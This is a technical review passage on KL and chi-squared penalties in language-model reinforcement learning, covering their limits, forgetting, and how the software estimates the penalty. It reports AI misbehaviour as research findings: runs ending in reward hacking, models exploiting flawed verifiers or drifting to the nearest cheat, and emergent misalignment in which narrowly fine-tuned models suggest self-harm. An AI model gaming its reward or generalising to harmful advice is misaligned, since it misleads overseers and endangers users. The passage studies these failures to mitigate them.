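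Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence raised the median score only from 16.81 to 16.94, but the runs were more consistent. GPT-4o-mini chose the chi-squared models over the default 52% to 54% of the time, and the KL models 12% to 54% of the time. The KL range was wider because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ once language models train on long conversations and tool use, but whether they do depends on what counts as a state. *TRACE* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a model alternates between writing and calling tools, with a KL penalty toward a reference policy, and the tools' outputs count as part of the environment. If the state is the whole transcript, those outputs are equally likely under both policies given the same history, so they cancel, and the KL penalty on occupancy equals the sum of the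 KL divergence over all the tokens. The penalties differ only if many transcripts can lead to the same state, such as the contents of a database or the balance of a bank account.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured how far the totals can grow. They compared a model's behaviour on command-line tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model's individual actions were fairly ordinary under the original model, with an average negative log-probability of 12.2 nats, against 10.3 for the original's own actions. But over a whole successful run by the trained model, including its written reasoning, the log-ratio between the two models reached about 228 nats, compared with about 26 for the original model's successful runs.

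A divergence of 228 nats is far too large to rule out rare accidents. Much of it was probably unnecessary for success. If the original model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that keeps only its successful runs diverges from it by 6.9 nats. The rest may be harmless differences in wording that add up over thousands of tokens, or it may include changes that matter, and we can't tell which from the total.

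Comparing single actions can also miss improvements. In other tests, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained and original models the same situations. The trained model chose better actions than the original in only 47% of coding situations and 43% of those in a grid game. Yet it solved 59% of the coding tasks within eight attempts, compared with 48% for the original, and it did better in about two-thirds of situations that followed a mistake. A harmful change could be just as hard to detect by comparing single actions.

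In some training methods, the KL penalty does not reflect even the total divergence. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for research on catalysts, divides the penalty by the length of the reply. At 0.02 nats per token, replies of 100 and 10,000 tokens therefore incur the same penalty, although their total divergences are 2 and 200 nats.

Recent theory for language-model agents does bound changes in occupancy, but only over one update or one turn. *TeamTR* (2026) converts the average KL divergence per token into a limit on how much one update can change the states a team of models visits. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds the change within a single turn, assuming both policies start the turn from the same history. Neither bound rules out drift away from the default over many updates or many turns.

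A penalty evaluated only on recorded states is weaker still. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) set out to match an expert's occupancy measure, but in practice they penalise differences in action at the states the expert visited. For the insulin controller, such a penalty would compare doses at glucose levels near 120 and never at 270.

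### Limits of the occupancy penalty

A designer needs r to set λ from the theorem, but calculating r requires the true reward. People can instead grade a sample of the default policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 0.9 if a reward model's mean squared error on that behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance. But a sample can miss rare errors large enough to change r, and if heavy-tailed errors make the proxy's variance infinite, r is undefined.

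*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. The paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose r. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. Choosing r this way avoids using the true reward, but the guarantee holds only if the chosen value is right.

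They also found that the discriminator in the original ORPO experiments had received too little training, and that some agents visited states and actions the default never reached, where the bound does not apply. Longer training greatly reduced these visits. However, the guaranteed accuracy of the estimated ratio improves only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

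Better estimates would not help if no penalty coefficient λ gives the desired result. Suppose a good policy earns 2 more units of proxy reward than the default at a divergence of 1, and a hacking policy earns 10 more than the default at a divergence of 3. After the penalty, the good policy scores higher than the default only if λ is below 2, and higher than the hacking policy only if λ is above 4.

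*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests for this problem in four grid worlds. In each of ten runs, it checks whether any λ would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe default and a hacking policy. When the policies chose actions with probabilities based on their estimated values, a suitable λ existed in every run of one grid world and in no run of the other three, under both KL and chi-squared. When the policies took their best action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random, a suitable λ existed for chi-squared in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the grid world.

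The test included only three policies per run, so a penalised agent might have found a fourth that was safe and somewhat better than the default. The result is also consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the exact optimum is no worse than the default. But in these grid worlds, a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack often ruled out the best policy too.

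## Wanted and unwanted departures, and training without the penalty

A KL penalty depends on how unlikely the agent's behaviour was under the default policy, not on whether it is an improvement. Suppose a medical chatbot's default policy recommends a new and better treatment one time in 1,000, and a dangerous one just as rarely. Always recommending either one gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the default. If the designer raises the penalty weight β to suppress the dangerous advice, the better treatment becomes just as hard to learn. Experiments on fine-tuned language models show both effects.

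### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models then began to give harmful answers on other subjects, such as suggesting self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to general behaviour "emergent misalignment". It worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer can cause it by accident.

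Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a defence. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, rather than reinforcement learning. They trained an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four fields. They added 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training text, to the usual prediction loss.

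The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. Each score comes from one training run. "General" covers open-ended questions outside the field, and "narrow" covers new questions within it. A high narrow score is a success here because it shows that the model learned the behaviour in the customer's data.

| Field | General, no defence | General, KL penalty | General, safety data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, KL penalty | Narrow, safety data |
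|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% in every field, although the two models were never compared on general questions during training. It also made incoherent answers rare. But it cut the narrow behaviour by 31% to 62%, so part of the protection may come from the model learning less.

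### What the penalty stops a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on harmless tasks. In one, the model simplified arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at its pre-fine-tuning levels of 0%, 1% and 0%. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48%, compared with 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

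The size of the penalty does not fully explain this failure. Suppose the correct answer is a single token to which the original model gives a probability of one in a million. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exact minimum of the combined loss would give that token a probability of about 68%, or 91% if the two policies were swapped in the KL term. The model may therefore have learned nothing because of how the software scaled the two terms, or because training stopped far short of the minimum.

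Reinforcement learning would have more trouble than supervised training with a correct answer that the default policy gives only one time in a million. The supervised loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer falls, but a pass/fail reward is at most 1 point. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give that answer only about 2% of the time.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. The answers were extracts from the text, so the model may not have needed to depart far from its usual behaviour once it could interpret the question.

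In their one reinforcement learning experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics. Averaged over three runs, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1. The test had only 100 problems, so the three-point gap could be due to chance. The experiment measured how the penalty affected learning, but did not test whether it prevents emergent misalignment under reinforcement learning.

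### Penalising only unwanted departures

The safety data in the table came from a method that targets the unwanted change more directly. Kaczér and colleagues scored each example in a general instruction dataset by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted its answer than the aligned model did. They removed refusals, then mixed the highest-scoring examples into the customer's data, adding 5% to its size. The model could still learn the narrow task, and learned the redefined symbols about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. But 11% to 15% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3% under the KL penalty.

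Another option is to apply the KL penalty only where behaviour should stay the same. *Selective Generalization*, a forum post, compares seven methods, including one that applies the penalty to examples of aligned behaviour but not to the new task. A model could then redefine a plus sign without being penalized. But the designer needs examples of the behaviour worth keeping, and the model may preserve it only on those examples. The post reports this kind of overfitting from mixing alignment examples into the training data. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent misalignment made the model worse at its task.

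The KL penalty's protection also depends on keeping it in place. Kaczér and colleagues report a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment spreads after only a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues also found that general misalignment can require smaller changes to a model's weights than misalignment in one field alone. If so, a penalised model may still be close to general misalignment when the penalty ends. A company that uses the penalty in its own fine-tuning therefore can't assume the model will stay safe when somebody else trains it.

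Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused general misalignment, and 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. This is a particular concern for defences that mix in extra data, since the added answers may change a model's style as well as its behaviour.

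### Reinforcement learning can stay close by itself

The KL penalty may not be the reason a trained model stays close to its default. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning without a penalty preserved earlier abilities far better than supervised fine-tuning did.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, especially after training on mathematics.

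To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem in which many policies are perfectly accurate. A network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Suppose the default answers 4 with probability 60%, some other even digit 10% of the time and an odd digit 30% of the time. Keeping only the even answers, in their original proportions, gives perfect accuracy at a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. Always answering 0 is equally accurate, but if the default answers 0 only 1% of the time, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Supervised labels can train the network toward the second policy, whereas reinforcement learning starts from answers the network already gives.

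Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the network on pictures of clothing, which it had also learned to classify before the fine-tuning. The KL divergence with the default first, KL(π0‖π), measured on the new digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. The usual order, KL(π‖π0), explained 93%, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL(π0‖π) explained 71%.

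They then calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy at the lowest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the policy it reaches and not from learning from reward itself.

They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always pass. If the model can represent it, this is the default policy filtered to passing answers, which a KL-penalised agent also approaches as β shrinks. In practice, training without the penalty can instead favour the most common passing answer, but this need not move the policy much further from the default, as the earlier example with three valid methods showed.

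The nearest successful policy can still be a bad one, because the filtered default keeps any cheats that pass. If only a cheat can pass, reinforcement learning tends toward the nearest cheat. Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether models kept their abilities, which doesn't show that their conduct remained acceptable.

### Training on the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty's contribution. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested each model on the other tasks, mathematics and two sets of safety questions. Reinforcement learning with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0) gave a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

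The table compares supervised fine-tuning with penalised reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both columns of changes are in percentage points, and a negative loss means the other scores improved.

| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 18.4 | 3.4 |
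| General knowledge | Supervised | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic game | Supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the current model generates itself. They illustrate this with a policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on outside data stretches the new curve and draws probability away from the old one. On-policy training mostly slides the new curve toward its target and leaves the old one in place. When they moved the target further away, on-policy training caused forgetting too. When the policy had only one curve, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than training on outside data, because the curve had to leave the old knowledge to reach the new task.

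In a separate experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues ruled out the explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. An on-policy method that used only correct answers retained earlier abilities about as well as one that also used wrong answers. A method that learned from correct and wrong answers written in advance forgot about as much as ordinary supervised training.

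The training data must stay reasonably fresh. Chen and colleagues also trained models on correct answers sampled once, from the initial model. These models forgot a great deal, even though such samples in principle represent the filtered default, the nearest perfect policy. Repeated training on a few fixed samples per question probably moved the models well past that policy. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the questions removed most of the forgetting.

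These experiments also weaken the evidence for a link between KL divergence and forgetting, since the correlation across models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. One Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after learning from its own initial answers, at an estimated divergence of 3 nats. When it was trained with reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game instead, it lost less than 1 point, although the estimated divergence was 35 nats. A low divergence on the new task is therefore not reliable evidence that behaviour elsewhere has stayed the same.

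The two papers suggest that, when the reward is accurate and the task is not too remote, much of a model's closeness to its default comes from on-policy training. They do not show that the penalty is unnecessary when the reward is flawed. In the school-maths runs with a small judge, the unpenalised model also trained on its own answers, yet its accuracy fell to 1.9%.

### Who still uses the penalty

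Reports on reasoning models differ on how strong the penalty should be. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. At that setting, one point of reward can outweigh 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty can hardly have kept the model's behaviour near the default. It probably prevented collapse by stopping runaway changes that earned no reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, recommends varying the penalty's strength by subject and says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

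Several developers of models that use tools have dropped the KL penalty. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on practice in 2026, Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also helped develop TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. A small penalty there made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty coefficient β to zero.

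Lambert gives two reasons for the change. The first is that automatic checkers are harder to exploit than learned reward models, though the flawed verifiers described earlier show that models can exploit them too. The second is that long tasks create a more urgent technical problem. To save time, developers let one copy of the model generate answers while another trains on them, and the two drift apart. In TMax, training was stable on tasks with fewer than five model turns, but instability grew on tasks with more than ten. Developers now often ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much.

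Limiting each update controls the policy's distance from a recent copy, not from the default. If each update shifts a bell-shaped policy by 0.001 nats in the same direction, 100 updates put it 10 nats from its starting point, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift. The limit can still slow the drift. Gao and colleagues note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO's limit on each update made the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly.

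A penalty toward the original default can also help when the copies drift apart. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on answers from copies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable at β = 0.005, but only if the software calculated the penalty in one of two ways.

Developers who drop the penalty cite learning speed, reward and stability. These reasons do not show that the resulting agents still behave in ways people accept, which was the purpose of the penalty.

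### How the software estimates KL divergence

A language model has too many possible replies for software to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let ρ = π0/π be the default's probability for a sampled token divided by the agent's. The three common estimators are

K1 = −ln ρ, K2 = ½(ln ρ)², K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

In the on-ramp example, the default stops 1% of the time and the agent stops 50% of the time, which gives a divergence of 1.61 nats. If the agent stops, K1 is 3.91 and K3 is 2.93. If it merges, K1 is −0.68 and K3 is 0.30. Both average to 1.61, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. K2 averages 3.94, so it is a poor estimate of the divergence itself.

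An accurate KL estimate can still train the agent badly. The software may subtract the estimate from the reward, so that the agent learns which actions lower the estimate. Or it may add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. The next table shows the average pull on the log-odds of an action, calculated for a single decision. Positive numbers mean a pull toward the default, and negative numbers mean a push away from it. The last column describes training runs by Shah and colleagues.

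| Estimator and position | Agent 50%, default 1% | Agent 1%, default 50% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1.15 | 0.05 | – |
| K1 in reward | 1.15 | 0.05 | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable at several settings |
| K2 in loss | 1.15 | 0.05 | Not tested |
| K3 in loss | 0.49 | 0.49 | Stable |
| K3 in reward | 0.66 | −0.44 | Partial or complete collapse |

Putting K3 in the reward can make the agent abandon ordinary behaviour. Suppose the default uses the left lane half the time and the agent uses it 1% of the time. Whenever the agent chooses the left lane, K3 is about 45, and subtracting this from the reward trains the agent to use that lane even less. Shah and colleagues saw the collapses at every β they tried, and attribute them to the bias and variance that come from putting K3 in the reward.

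Using K3 in the loss amounts to penalising the swapped divergence, KL(π0‖π), which does little to deter actions the default rarely takes. If the default stopped on the ramp one time in a million instead of one time in a hundred, the exact pull on an agent that stops half the time would rise from 1.15 to 3.45, but K3's pull would rise only from 0.49 to 0.50.

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used K1 and the DeepSeekMath model used K3. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and put the KL term in the loss to keep each answer's relative score simple to calculate. Many later projects copied this choice. Shah and colleagues compared the two stable arrangements at β = 0.05 and found that K1 in the reward did better. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science, which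 was not part of the training. With a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

Developers have started to correct the estimators. *DeepSeek-V3.2* makes the gradient unbiased by multiplying K3 by the current model's probability for a token, divided by the probability from the older copy that generated it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 in the loss because K2 has the correct gradient and avoids K3's exponential, which can become unstable over long sequences. Two models trained with a KL penalty at the same β may therefore have been restrained quite differently.

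### How much depends on staying near a known-good model

Commentators on AI safety forums disagree about how much staying close to the pretrained model contributes to safety. Optimists argue that modern training should seldom produce a plan unlike anything that has succeeded before, because it makes small changes to the probabilities of actions the model already takes. This is a response to the worry that a powerful optimiser might satisfy a request in a disastrous way, such as blowing up a burning building to get someone out. Some go further and treat closeness as essential, because they think a model that moves far from ordinary text is likely to find unintended ways to score well.

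The experiments on forgetting give this argument some support, since on-policy training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. But an agent can still reach strange behaviour through a series of small rewarded steps. The model that filled its replies with the word "the" got there this way.

Sceptics reply that the penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural. A model could write fluent, sensible paragraphs that lead to an obvious exploit, because choosing a different plan may require only a few unusual tokens. Others object to moving away from a known-safe policy in small steps, each with its own KL budget. Random changes of that size might be harmless, but an optimiser can concentrate the whole change in the few situations where it does the most damage. A common reply is that a pretrained model has no goals of its own and plans poorly over long periods, so it is unlikely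 to seek out those situations. This argument becomes weaker as developers train models to carry out long tasks, and several developers have dropped the penalty in that kind of training.
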